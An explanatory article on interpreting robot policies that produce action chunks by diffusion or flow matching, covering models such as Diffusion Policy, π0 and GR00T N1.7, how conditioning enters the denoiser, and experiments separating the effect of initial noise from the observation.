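# Interpreting robot policies that generate actions by diffusion or flow matching

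## How these policies turn random noise into robot motion

A robot policy maps what a robot senses to what its motors do next. The inputs are usually camera images, joint positions and, in newer systems, a written instruction. The output is a command, a short list of numbers that the robot carries out in one tick of its clock (a control step). Since 2023, many policies have produced commands roughly the way image generators produce pictures. A neural network starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes until they form a short stretch of motion. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's output from its internal activity. Most of its methods come from work on language models, where one pass through the network yields one output, and they fit the newer robot policies badly in some respects.

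### Copying demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person drives the robot through a task, often by remote control, while software records each observation together with the command the person gave. A network then learns to predict the command from the observation. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. In its simplest form it is ordinary regression, which minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded commands.

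Plain regression goes wrong when the demonstrations show several good ways to act in the same situation. Suppose a robot must get behind a block to push it. Some demonstrators go round the left side and others round the right. These distinct ways of acting are called modes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RDT-1B* that a deterministic map fitted to such data learns the average of the modes, which may be an action that cannot work, such as driving straight into the block. In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) report a milder form of this problem on real robots. When they replaced their diffusion output with a simple one trained on squared error, they got what they call "hedging" policies, which moved very slowly and sometimes failed to rotate the gripper.

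Liu and colleagues also trained a regression version of their own model and tested both versions in eight trials per condition. The regression version washed an unfamiliar cup in one trial, against four for the diffusion version, and poured the instructed amount of water in one trial, against all eight. The difference in pouring the instructed amount is hard to attribute to chance. In a third test, pouring in an unfamiliar room, the versions differed by only one trial, with four successes for regression and five for diffusion.

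A policy that samples from the whole distribution of demonstrated actions avoids averaging them, because each sample can land in one mode. Because the sampling is random, the same observation can lead to different motions on different calls.

### Predict a chunk, execute part of it

If the policy sampled each command separately, consecutive samples could come from different modes, and the arm would jitter between left and right. So each policy call generates an action chunk, a sequence of future commands. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds that chunks also help when demonstrators pause, because a policy that predicts one command at a time easily learns to copy the pause and then gets stuck in it.

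The robot usually executes only the first part of the chunk, then takes a new observation and calls the policy again. This is called receding-horizon control. Executing more commands per call makes the motion more consistent but slows the reaction to anything unexpected. Chi and colleagues varied the number of commands executed per call and found that 8 worked best on most of their tasks. The University of Washington's lecture slides, *Diffusion Policy* (2024), list the original configuration as 16 commands predicted and 8 executed.

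These policies therefore take two kinds of step, which are easy to confuse. Each control step executes one command. Denoising steps happen within a policy call, before the robot moves on the new chunk. Each one revises the entire chunk, so the fifth denoising step has no particular connection to the fifth command. The model in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), built at the company Physical Intelligence, takes ten denoising steps per call to produce 50 commands. Robots that run at 50 commands per second execute 25 of them before the policy is called again, so a minute of motion takes 3,000 control steps, 120 policy calls and 1,200 denoising steps.

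### Flow matching on a single number

π0 generates its chunks by flow matching, the simpler of the two methods in use. Training takes a demonstrated chunk, draws Gaussian noise of the same shape and mixes the two:

x = (1 - tau) · noise + tau · action

The number tau is the flow time. At tau = 0 the mixture x is pure noise, and at tau = 1 it is the demonstrated action. Along this straight line x changes at a constant rate, action minus noise. The network sees x, tau and the observation, and training minimises the squared error between its output v and that rate:

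loss = average of ‖v(x, tau, observation) - (action - noise)‖²

The average runs over demonstrations, noise draws and values of tau. The function v is called the velocity field, because it gives the direction and speed at which a noisy chunk should move. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, noise minus action. That does not agree with their own interpolation and update rule, which require action minus noise.)

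To generate a chunk, the policy draws fresh noise, which later analysis calls the initial noise, and follows the velocity field from tau = 0 to tau = 1. It does so by Euler integration, the most basic numerical method: evaluate v, move a small distance in that direction, evaluate again. With ten steps the rule is

new x = x + 0.1 · v(x, tau, observation)

If a chunk is a single number and the training set contains exactly one action for the current observation, 0.6, a perfectly trained network outputs v = (0.6 - x) / (1 - tau), the velocity that reaches 0.6 in the time remaining. If the initial noise is -0.8, the starting velocity is 0.6 - (-0.8) = 1.4, and the first Euler step, of size 0.1, moves x by 0.14.

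| Flow time tau | Noisy action x | Velocity v | Predicted clean action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | -0.80 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | -0.66 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | -0.10 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | | |

Ten steps of 0.14 cover the distance of 1.4, so the sample ends at 0.6. If the noise had been 1.1, the velocity would have been -0.5 and each step -0.05, and the sample would still have ended at 0.6. When the demonstrations show only one possible action, the noise doesn't affect the result.

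The last column gives the predicted clean action, x + (1 - tau)v. At any point in the process, this is where the chunk would end up if the current velocity held for the rest of the way. It matters a good deal for interpretation because it turns a half-noisy chunk, which means little to a human reader, into a motion one could plot.

With a single demonstrated action, the prediction is right from the first step. In general, a network trained on squared error outputs the average of all the actions that could have produced the x it sees. At tau = 0 the noisy chunk carries no information about the action, so the predicted clean action is the mean of the demonstrated actions for that observation. If the data held 0.6 and -0.6 equally often, the first prediction would be 0, the same average that made plain regression fail. But a flow policy takes more steps, and these read an x that has already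 moved to one side, so the prediction can move from the average toward the action on that side.

Black and colleagues suspect that the mean action given an observation is hard to learn, although the mean is thought to be easy to learn in image generation. They reason that a camera view narrows down the right action far more than a caption narrows down a picture. They therefore drew tau from a distribution that favours the noisy end during training, but did not test this hypothesis separately.

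### Diffusion, and which way time runs

Denoising diffusion is the older method, and Diffusion Policy uses it. Training again corrupts a demonstrated chunk with noise, at one of K levels. The network learns to estimate the noise that went in, and it does so given the observation. Generation starts at level K with pure noise and applies the same update until level 0:

next x = α · (x - γ · estimated noise + fresh noise)

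The coefficients α and γ, and the size of the fresh noise, follow a fixed schedule. The fresh noise is optional. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) describes both variants. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) sampling adds fresh noise at every step. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) sampling leaves it out, so the observation and the initial noise fully determine the result. Flow matching is deterministic in the same sense by construction. This makes motions easier to explain, because fixing the initial noise makes a policy call repeatable. Under DDPM sampling, one has to record every later draw as well.

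DDIM also lets a policy generate actions in fewer steps than the number of noise levels used in training. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 levels and generated with 10 steps, which took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. They also worked out a case that matches the numerical example above, in which the demonstrator follows a fixed linear rule, so that each state has exactly one action, and the policy predicts a single command. In this case, DDIM sampling converges to the demonstrator's action.

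Diffusion and flow matching are similar enough that Black and colleagues call flow matching a variant of diffusion. Both feed the network a weighted mixture of noise and action; only the weights differ. If the mixture and its weights are known, simple algebra can recover any two of the noise, the clean action and the velocity from the third. The network outputs the noise in Diffusion Policy, the velocity in π0, and the clean action in RDT, the model of Liu and colleagues. A predicted clean action is therefore available at every denoising step in all three models, though it has to be computed from the network's output in Diffusion Policy and π0.

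Diffusion papers usually count noise levels down, from K for pure noise to 0 for the finished action. Flow-matching papers differ on which end of the time scale is noise. Black and colleagues put noise at 0. Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), who work on a direct successor of π0 in *MambaAct*, put noise at 1, train towards noise minus action and integrate backwards. Replacing their time t with 1 - tau and flipping the sign of the velocity converts their convention to that of Black and colleagues. Because an early step in one paper can have the same time value as a late step in another, readers comparing results have to check each paper's convention.

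### The models

Diffusion Policy was a method for training one policy per task or benchmark. Chi and colleagues tested it on 15 tasks and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier approaches.

Octo and RDT applied the idea to large pooled datasets. Octo learned from 800,000 recorded episodes on many kinds of robot, and its two released versions have only 27 and 93 million parameters. A transformer processes the observation and instruction once, then a small three-layer network does all 20 denoising steps. RDT is a diffusion transformer with 1.2 billion parameters for two-armed robots, which can do a task in more ways than one-armed robots can. A faster sampler cut its denoising from 100 steps to 5, which lets it produce six action chunks, or 381 commands, per second.

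π0 belongs to a class called vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which build on a network already trained on images and text. In π0 that network, the backbone, is the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma. Black and colleagues added an action expert of 300 million parameters, which runs at every denoising step while the backbone runs once per call. They trained the whole on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Physical Intelligence followed it with *π0.5* (2025), aimed at generalisation to new surroundings, and with π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe as a steerable generalist. Much of the interpretability work uses π0.5.

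Nvidia's GR00T series targets humanoid robots. *GR00T N1* (2025) introduced the first model, which joins a vision-language backbone to a diffusion-transformer action module. The backbone has 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters. By late 2026, the two-part design used in π0 and GR00T had become standard. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (Kuramshin, Cloutier et al., 2026) describes the prevailing VLA as a backbone that encodes images and language, plus a smaller expert that decodes an action chunk by diffusion or flow matching. Models differ in how they pass the encoded images and words to the expert.

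The number of passes can be changed, and engineers have good reason to reduce it. Pham and colleagues found that the ten denoising steps of π0.5 took 70.1% of the total time of a policy call. In the timings for the original π0, the steps took 27 of 73 milliseconds, so the share depends heavily on the set-up. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses only one Euler step. It modifies π0.5 so that generation starts from the previous ten executed commands, which are much closer to the next ten than random noise is. With only one step, the difficulties of multi-step analysis largely disappear, but ten steps were still a common setting for flow-matching VLAs in 2026.

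### Push-T and LIBERO

Push-T, one of two test beds that recur in the experiments, is a small task in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. The simulated version scores how much of the target the block covers. Each command has only two numbers, so a whole chunk can be drawn as a path on the page. The tool can approach the block from either side, so the modes are visible in these drawings. In a case study of one such position, Chi and colleagues found that Diffusion Policy went left or right about equally often and kept to the same side throughout a rollout (one complete attempt at the task). Two older methods favoured one side, and a third did not keep to either.

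LIBERO is a simulated benchmark for robot arms that follow written instructions. Its standard evaluation has four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10) with ten tasks each. Pham and colleagues ran 50 attempts per task, with the policy generating chunks of ten commands and being called again after every five. They warn that good scores can hide overfitting to the benchmark's look, because policies may degrade under small changes. They therefore also tested on LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 altered tasks that vary the camera, lighting, layout, wording and other conditions. If an interpretability study uses only standard LIBERO, a mechanism it finds may be specific to scenes the policy has practically memorised.

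### Tools that expect one pass

Interpretability tools include probing, which trains a small model to read some quantity from a network's activations. For example, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla probed the action expert of π0.5 for the direction of motion and the state of the gripper. Attribution estimates how much each input or internal component contributed to an output, often using gradients. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder, which *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies to VLAs, rewrites dense activations as a few active features that a person may be able to interpret one by one.

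Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) do this by intervening on internal representations. Wagenmaker and colleagues use "steering" to mean choosing the initial noise, without intervening inside the network.

Researchers have already applied these tools to multi-step policies; *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses attribution and activation patching on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. But Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues caution in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that insights from language models do not carry over trivially, partly because of the diffusion components. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, written for a 2026 workshop at the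 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies seven assumptions behind the language-model tools. Among them are a single residual stream (the running sum that each layer reads and adds to), a single matrix that turns activations into words, layers of the same kind, one forward pass per output, and a target token to check the answer against. The guide sorts VLAs into seven architecture types and finds that each violates between two and six of these assumptions. Its main warning is that the tools fail without visible signs, still returning plausible numbers whose meaning has changed.

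π0 illustrates several of the breaks. Its backbone and action expert have separate weights and different widths, so there are two streams. Its output layer produces velocities, which correspond to no vocabulary. No single correct command exists to compare against when the demonstrations allow two routes round a block. And every activation in the action expert takes ten values per policy call, one for each denoising step.

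The last point is a problem even in the one-number example. Suppose an intervention on one component of the network adds 0.5 to the velocity at a single step. If this is the last step, x moves by 0.19 instead of 0.14, and the robot receives 0.65 instead of 0.6. If it is any of the nine earlier steps, the later steps start from the displaced x and still bring it to exactly 0.6. The measured effect of the same intervention is therefore 0.05 or zero, depending only on the step at which it is made.

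## Where images and instructions enter the denoiser

These policies compute some activations before denoising starts, so those activations don't belong to any particular denoising step. The camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions (its state) stay fixed during a policy call, so a policy can encode them once and reuse the result at every step. These encoded inputs are called the conditioning. The network that reads them at each step is the denoiser, which in a VLA is the action expert.

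Most designs carry the conditioning into the denoiser by one of two operations. The simpler is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. A separate network turns the conditioning into a scale γ and a shift β for each channel of a layer, and the layer's activation h becomes

γ · h + β

The other operation is attention, which transformers use to move information between tokens. A token is a vector that stands for an image patch, a piece of text or, in these policies, one noisy command. An attention layer computes a query from each receiving token, and a key and a value from each token that can supply information. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value reaches the receiving token. In self-attention, all the tokens come from one sequence. In cross-attention, the noisy commands provide the queries, and the encoded observation provides the keys and values.

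### Diffusion Policy and Octo

Diffusion Policy has a convolutional and a transformer version. Both encode each camera view with a ResNet-18, a standard image network. This encoding happens once per policy call, regardless of the number of denoising steps.

In the convolutional version, the noisy chunk passes through a U-Net, which slides small filters along the chunk's time axis. Chi and colleagues apply FiLM to every convolution layer. *Crossway Diffusion* (2023), which builds on this version, specifies that FiLM is applied between the two convolutions of each residual block. The denoising step also enters through FiLM. *Freeze, Share, Shrink* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a conditioning network that joins the observation features to a 256-number code for the step and computes the scales and shifts from both. The scales and shifts therefore change from step to step, even though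 the image features stay constant through a call.

The transformer version treats each noisy command as a token and puts a token encoding the denoising step before them. Every block receives the observation through a cross-attention layer.

The original Diffusion Policy takes no written instruction. For LIBERO, Zhou and colleagues used a variant that appends an encoding of the instruction to the image features and robot state. The instruction then affects the denoiser only through the same scales and shifts.

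Octo has the narrowest connection between its transformer and its denoiser. The transformer processes the instruction and the image patches together with an added readout token, which can attend to the other tokens but which they cannot attend to. The readout token's output, a single vector of 768 numbers in the larger model, is all the denoiser receives about the scene and the task. At each step, the small denoising head takes this vector, the noisy chunk and the step index as input. Ghosh and colleagues also tried giving the model the robot's state, but those policies seemed generally worse. They suspect that the strong correlation between the state and the next action interfered with training.

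### RDT

RDT encodes images and text with separate pretrained networks, both frozen during training. The robot state, the control frequency and the denoising step each become one token in the same sequence as the 64 noisy commands. Image and text tokens enter through cross-attention, with layers alternating between the two.

Liu and colleagues chose this arrangement because an observation yields far more image tokens than text tokens, and they argue that the images keep the text from having much influence when one layer receives both. They tested this on the task of filling a cup one-third full of water, using models without pretraining, and the models followed instructions less well when every layer received both inputs.

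This design helps with interpretation because the image encoder doesn't receive the instruction. The image tokens therefore contain no information about it, so blocking the text layers removes the instruction completely. The robot state is harder to isolate because its token takes part in self-attention with the noisy commands. From the first layer onwards, the token's activations differ between denoising steps even though the joints have not moved.

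### π0 and π0.5

In π0, the backbone and the action expert form one 18-layer transformer with two sets of weights, which interact only in the self-attention layers. The tokens fall into three blocks: images and instruction, then robot state, then noisy commands. Each token can attend only to its own block and to earlier ones. The first two blocks therefore don't depend on the noisy commands, so the policy can compute their keys and values once and store them. At each denoising step, only the 50 command tokens pass through the network. At every layer, they attend to each other and to the keys and values stored for that layer.

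Black and colleagues report that encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds and the pass over the observation takes 32, both once per call. A single denoising step takes 2.7 milliseconds.

The expert runs at every step, but it doesn't have to reprocess the state token each time. Although that token passes through the expert's weights, Black and colleagues gave it its own block so that its keys and values could be cached as well.

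Removing the instruction is harder here than in RDT because image and text tokens share a block in which each can attend to all the others. From the second layer on, the keys and values stored at image positions can contain information from the instruction. If an experimenter stops the expert from attending to the text positions, that information can still reach it through the image positions.

In π0, a small network merges the flow time with each noisy command before the first layer. *π0.5* instead feeds the flow time into adaptive normalisation at every layer of the expert. Ordinary RMS normalisation divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square size and applies a fixed learned scale, whereas the adaptive version computes the scale from the flow time. This is modulation, much like FiLM, but it carries only the flow time, and images and words still enter through attention.

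The robot state also enters π0.5 differently than it enters π0. According to Kuramshin and colleagues, the π0.5 backbone receives the state, rounded into bins, along with the images and the instruction. The expert in π0.5 has no state token, so a finding about how π0's expert handles joint positions may not hold for π0.5.

### GR00T N1.7

GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA, 2026), released in April, uses a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, to encode the images and instruction once per call. Its denoiser has 32 layers, which alternate between cross-attention to these encodings and self-attention. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports that, by default, only every fourth layer admits language tokens, so 8 of the 16 cross-attention layers can attend to the instruction directly and the other 8 attend only to image tokens. The paper also found a periodic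 pattern in how the layers respond to changed instructions.

Flow time enters through adaptive layer normalisation, much as it does in π0.5. According to the model card of *GR00T H N1.7*, a derivative of the model, the robot state sits beside the actions in the self-attention sequence, so the state's activations change at every denoising step, as in RDT.

### What runs once and what runs at every step

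| Model | How images and words enter | How flow time or step enters | Once per policy call | At every denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, convolutional | FiLM throughout the U-Net (images only in the original) | Same scales and shifts | Image features | Scales and shifts, whole U-Net |
| Diffusion Policy, transformer | Cross-attention in every block (images only) | Extra token before the commands | Observation embeddings | Command and step tokens, all blocks |
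| Octo | One readout vector | Input to the head | Entire transformer | Three-layer head |
| RDT | Cross-attention, images and words in alternate layers | Extra token | Image and text encodings | Whole diffusion transformer, including state token |
| π0 | Attention to stored keys and values at every layer | Merged with the commands at the input | Backbone, state token | Command tokens through the expert |
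| π0.5 | As in π0 | Adaptive normalisation at every expert layer | Backbone, which also reads the state | Command tokens through the expert |
| GR00T N1.7 | Cross-attention every second layer, words every fourth | Adaptive normalisation | Backbone | All 32 denoiser layers, including state token |

In the cross-attention designs, the keys and values computed from the encoded images and words are also the same at every denoising step, whether or not the software stores them.

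Editing something the policy computes once per call affects every denoising step in that call. An edit inside the denoiser affects only the steps where the experimenter applies it, so a description of the edit has to list those steps. With ten denoising steps, "layer 5 of the action expert" refers to ten sets of activations per call, while "layer 5 of the backbone" refers to one.

An edit to the stored conditioning can have no effect if the last denoising step doesn't read it. Take the single-number policy, whose only demonstrated action is 0.6, and suppose the edit turns the observation into one for which the demonstrators chose 0.4. If all ten steps read the edited conditioning, each moves the sample toward 0.4, and the result is 0.4. If the first nine read the edited conditioning and the tenth reads the original, the tenth covers whatever distance remains to 0.6, and the edit has no effect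 on the action. With several modes, the edit could still change the action, because the first nine steps might move the sample toward a different mode, where the tenth would leave it.

The division also limits what researchers can learn from the backbone. In all these designs, information flows only from the conditioning to the denoiser, so nothing computed just once per call can depend on the initial noise. If two calls with the same observation send the arm in different directions, the backbone's activations are identical in both, and the difference must arise in the denoiser.

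Policies that use FiLM differ in whether they compute its scales and shifts once per call or at every denoising step. Diffusion Policy recomputes them at every step because the step code is one of their inputs. The MambaAct model of Pham and colleagues adds flow time separately and reuses one set of FiLM values for the whole call. Changing a scale in MambaAct therefore affects all ten steps, whereas in Diffusion Policy an experimenter has to repeat the change at each step.

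### Can the conditioning carry the whole task?

If the conditioning contained everything specific to a task, someone interpreting the policy could largely ignore the denoiser and its many steps. Zhou and colleagues tested a related idea with a training method called the Decoupled Action Expert. They first train a denoiser to produce arm movements conditioned only on the arm's joint positions, without images or instructions. Then they freeze it, attach new observation encoders and a new conditioning network, and train only these on task demonstrations. If the resulting policy works, the frozen denoiser didn't need training on the link between observations and actions.

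They compared this with ordinary training on LIBERO and on eight tasks from MimicGen, a simulated benchmark with automatically generated demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Denoiser | Conditioning | MimicGen, normal | MimicGen, frozen | LIBERO, normal | LIBERO, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 244 million parameters | FiLM | 63.6 | 62.2 | 79.3 | 76.8 |
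| Simple feed-forward network, 5 million | FiLM | 65.9 | 61.2 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| Transformer | Cross-attention | 60.4 | 19.4 | 76.4 | 5.9 |

Freezing reduced performance only slightly with FiLM, but the cross-attention transformer nearly stopped working. Among the FiLM networks, the U-Net's drop on MimicGen is within the variation between seeds, though its drop on LIBERO and the small network's 4.7-point drop on MimicGen appear to be real effects. The small network also beat the U-Net under normal training, with about one fiftieth of the parameters, which suggests that the U-Net is far larger than these tasks require.

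The transformer differs from the U-Net in more than its conditioning, so Zhou and colleagues also tested seven conditioning mechanisms on the same transformer. Under normal training, all seven succeeded in 56% to 64% of MimicGen attempts. With the denoiser frozen, two forms of adaptive layer normalisation did no worse, and adaptive RMS normalisation fell from 63.8% to 60.0%. Success with FiLM fell from 59.5% to 51.8%, and with the conditioning added to the activations it fell from 57.0% to 45.3%. The two methods that supply the conditioning as tokens fell the most, cross-attention from 61.3% to 19.8% and prefix tokens, which join the sequence, from 56.3% to 19.5%. This comparison used a single seed, but drops of around 40 points are too large to attribute to seed variation.

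Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to where the weights are. Cross-attention computes keys and values with matrices inside the denoiser, so freezing them leaves them fitted to the inputs seen in the first stage. Modulation processes its inputs in a network outside the denoiser, which the second stage can replace. This explanation fits the results, but the mechanisms also differ in how much the second stage can train. With modulation it trains a new network with access to every layer, while with cross-attention it can adapt only what comes before the frozen matrices. Testing cross-attention with trainable key and value matrices would help separate these explanations, but that version is not among the seven.

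Zhou and colleagues also give good evidence that the frozen denoiser does not need to have seen the benchmark tasks. In the main experiment, its first-stage data came from the benchmarks' own demonstrations with the images removed, so it had already been trained on the movements it later had to produce. They then repeated the first stage with about 76,000 real-robot trajectories from DROID, whose tasks and environments do not overlap with the benchmarks. With this data, the frozen U-Net reached 63.8% on MimicGen and came within one point of normal training on LIBERO.

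The denoiser seems to need something quite general from the first stage. Removing the joint-position conditioning, or replacing it with the target trajectory, left success on MimicGen at 62% to 64%. A frozen denoiser with random weights scored zero on all eight tasks.

That zero also shows why an interpreter still has to study the denoiser despite this result. The conditioning network receives the observation and the denoising step, but not the noisy chunk. Only the denoiser combines the chunk with the observation, so it has to compute the direction in which the chunk should move. Zhou and colleagues accordingly claim only that training the conditioning is enough to adapt the policy to a task. They leave open whether most of the task-relevant computation happens in the conditioning network or in the frozen denoiser.

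An experiment on a full VLA supports the same conclusion by training the other half of the policy. Kuramshin and colleagues adapted π0.5 to a robot hand with several fingers, which it had never controlled, by freezing the backbone and training the action expert and its connections to the backbone. A second learned policy then chose the initial noise. On two simulated tasks, the combination succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts at the object placements used in training, and it was the best of five recipes. They fine-tuned each recipe only once, and the noise-choosing policy had its own view of the scene, so the success can't be attributed to the expert alone. Still, a policy can apparently learn new skills when either half is trained, so success after training one half is weak evidence of where a normally trained model keeps its knowledge of the task.

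Zhou and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and tested no VLA, though they expect their main findings to transfer. They point out in support that π0.5 and the first GR00T model have adopted modulation. But they acknowledge that π0.5 uses adaptive normalisation for the flow time, while images and words still enter by attention. GR00T N1.7 has the same split. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, attention was the kind of conditioning that failed once the denoiser was frozen.

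## Separating the effect of the random noise from the effect of the observation

With a deterministic sampler, an action chunk is a function of two inputs, the conditioning c and the initial noise ε:

chunk = F(c, ε)

An experimenter can set both the noise and the observation. Running the policy on one observation with many noise samples shows how much the noise affects the action in that scene, but not whether a given noise sample has the same effect in other scenes. Testing that requires running every noise sample with every observation, which statisticians call a crossed design.

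### Splitting the variance

Suppose again that a chunk is a single number, and that the experiment has two scenes and two noise samples.

| | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Scene B | 0.1 | -0.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Scene A averages 0.3 above the overall average and scene B 0.3 below it. Noise 1 averages 0.1 above it and noise 2 0.1 below. Adding these offsets to the overall average reproduces every cell exactly, so the total variance of 0.10 splits into 0.09 from the observation and 0.01 from the noise.

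Now swap the two numbers in scene B. The noise still moves the action equally far in each scene, but in opposite directions. Both noise samples now average 0.3, so the noise term is zero, and its 0.01 has moved to the interaction, which is whatever the row and column averages leave unexplained. In general,

variance of the chunk = observation term + noise term + interaction term

The observation term is the variance of the row averages, and the noise term is the variance of the column averages. For a real action chunk, one puts the entries on a common scale and adds their variances.

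A large noise term means that a noise sample acts like a fixed offset whatever the camera shows, while a large interaction means that the sample's effect depends on the scene. Some interaction is unavoidable if the demonstrations contain only one action for some scenes and several for others, because the noise then matters only in the scenes with several.

The result depends on which scenes the experimenter picks, since more varied scenes increase the observation's share. The observations should also come from recordings. In a live rollout, each observation depends on earlier actions and therefore on earlier noise, so the two inputs are no longer independent.

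DDPM sampling adds fresh noise at each denoising step, which also varies the chunk. With one run per cell, almost all of this extra variation ends up in the interaction term and looks like a dependence on the scene. To avoid this, the experimenter can draw the whole sequence of noise once and reuse it with every observation. Each noise sample then contains up to 17,600 numbers instead of 1,600, assuming ten-step sampling and a chunk the size of π0's (50 commands of 32 numbers each). Alternatively, the experimenter can run each cell several times and report the spread within cells as a fourth term.

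### The same noise pushes the same way in different scenes

In *ε̃*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on every combination of 64 noise samples and 120 conditioning inputs, using LIBERO scenes. This produced 7,680 action chunks per model. For each conditioning input, they averaged the chunks over the noise samples and subtracted that average from each chunk, leaving the deviation caused by the noise.

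They found that the same noise sample tends to push the action in a similar direction across different observations and instructions. Reversing the sign of every number in the noise tends to reverse the push.

A simple property of the noise, which Lee and colleagues call the temporal mean, would explain both findings. It is the average of the noise in one coordinate of the action, such as the hand's sideways motion, over all the steps of the chunk. This average is the same in every scene and changes sign when the noise does.

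The average of the noise over a chunk's H steps can differ noticeably from zero, even though each value comes from a distribution with mean zero. The average of H independent standard Gaussian values has a standard deviation of 1/√H, which is about 0.14 for a 50-step chunk. Roughly a third of draws therefore give an average further than 0.14 from zero, and about one in twenty gives one further than 0.28. The standard deviation is larger for shorter chunks, and is 0.32 for the ten-step chunks that π0.5 used in these LIBERO experiments.

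A constant offset also moves the robot further than fluctuations of the same size. The LIBERO commands are relative movements, so the same sideways offset in all ten commands adds up to ten times that offset, while fluctuations around the average cancel.

To test the explanation, Lee and colleagues compared two vectors for each noise sample. The first is the sample's mean over time in each action coordinate. The second is the action deviation, averaged over the chunk and the 120 conditioning inputs. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over noise samples, the similarity was 0.98 for π0, 0.96 for π0.5 and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7.

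Averaging over scenes removes anything scene-specific, so these figures could overstate how well the temporal mean predicts a single policy call. But the relationship also holds in individual calls. A second measurement, without that averaging, gave cosines of 0.88 for π0.5 and 0.89 for GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO, and 0.96 and 0.91 for two other versions of GR00T N1.7 trained on the robot datasets Fractal and Bridge.

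The chunk-wide push accounts for only part of the noise's effect. It produced 77% of the noise-induced variation in π0.5 on LIBERO and 29% in GR00T N1.7. In the Fractal and Bridge versions it produced only 4% to 5%, and the rest of the variation was in the shape of the motion within the chunk.

This limits what we can learn from the experiment about the variance split. Lee and colleagues did not report the three terms. Their nearest measure is the average cosine between the pushes that one noise sample gives in two different scenes, which was 0.87 on Fractal and 0.95 on Bridge. These high values mean the chunk-wide push behaves largely like a noise term. But the push is a small part of the variation in those two models, and the cosine does not show whether the rest is noise or interaction.

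### Why the push survives denoising

Lee and colleagues derive the effect for an ideally trained policy, on the assumption that the demonstrated actions for each observation follow a Gaussian distribution. The argument is easiest to follow with a single number. Let the demonstrated action have mean μ and standard deviation s. At flow time tau, the training mixture x then has mean tau · μ and variance

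V = (1 - tau)² + tau² · s²

A network trained on squared error outputs the average of (action - noise) given x. For Gaussian variables this average is a linear function of x:

v = μ + (tau · s² - (1 - tau)) / V · (x - tau · μ)

The numerator of the fraction is exactly half the rate at which V changes with tau. It follows that (x - tau · μ) / √V stays constant while the policy follows the velocity field. At tau = 0, V is 1 and this quantity equals the noise. At tau = 1, V is s², so

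action = μ + s · noise

If the demonstrations never vary, s is zero and the noise has no effect, as in the earlier example with the single action 0.6.

For a chunk, the covariance matrix Σ takes the place of s². It records how the demonstrated commands at different steps vary together, and the same calculation applies along each of its principal directions:

chunk = μ + Σ^(1/2) · ε

Here Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Both μ and Σ can depend on the observation. The formula applies to each action coordinate separately, because Lee and colleagues assume that the coordinates are independent and share one Σ.

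Averaging the formula over the steps of the chunk gives the push. Among noise samples with the same temporal mean, the expected push is that mean multiplied by a gain,

gain = (sum of all entries of Σ^(1/2)) / H

which is always positive. The push therefore points the same way as the temporal mean in every scene, although its size can differ between scenes. The measured gains on LIBERO were 0.87 for π0.5 and 1.06 for GR00T N1.7.

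Real policies take a few Euler steps instead of following the velocity field exactly. Lee and colleagues prove that this changes the size of the gain but not its sign. They also relax the Gaussian assumption, so that the shape of the motion can follow any distribution, provided that the motion's average over the chunk is Gaussian and independent of the shape. The proof still excludes the important case where a robot can pass a block on the left or the right, because the average sideways motion then forms two clusters.

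In this derivation, an ideal flow policy reproduces the spread of its demonstrations, and the noise selects a point within that spread, so the push from the noise is not a defect of the network. Comparing the measured gains with the spread in the training data could show whether the noise has a larger effect in the trained models than their demonstrations justify.

### Removing the push

Lee and colleagues tested two corrections. The first subtracts the temporal mean from the initial noise and leaves the network unchanged. The second gives the network the same demonstrated chunk mixed once with ε and once with -ε during training, and adds a loss term that penalises differences between the two predicted clean actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

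| Version | π0.5, LIBERO | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | π0.5, real robot | GR00T N1.7, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.8 | 71.8 | 40 | 28 |
| Temporal mean removed | 96.7 | 75.3 | 50 | 38 |
| Trained on opposite noise pairs | 96.9 | 75.6 | 48 | 48 |
| Both | 98.6 | 77.3 | 68 | 60 |

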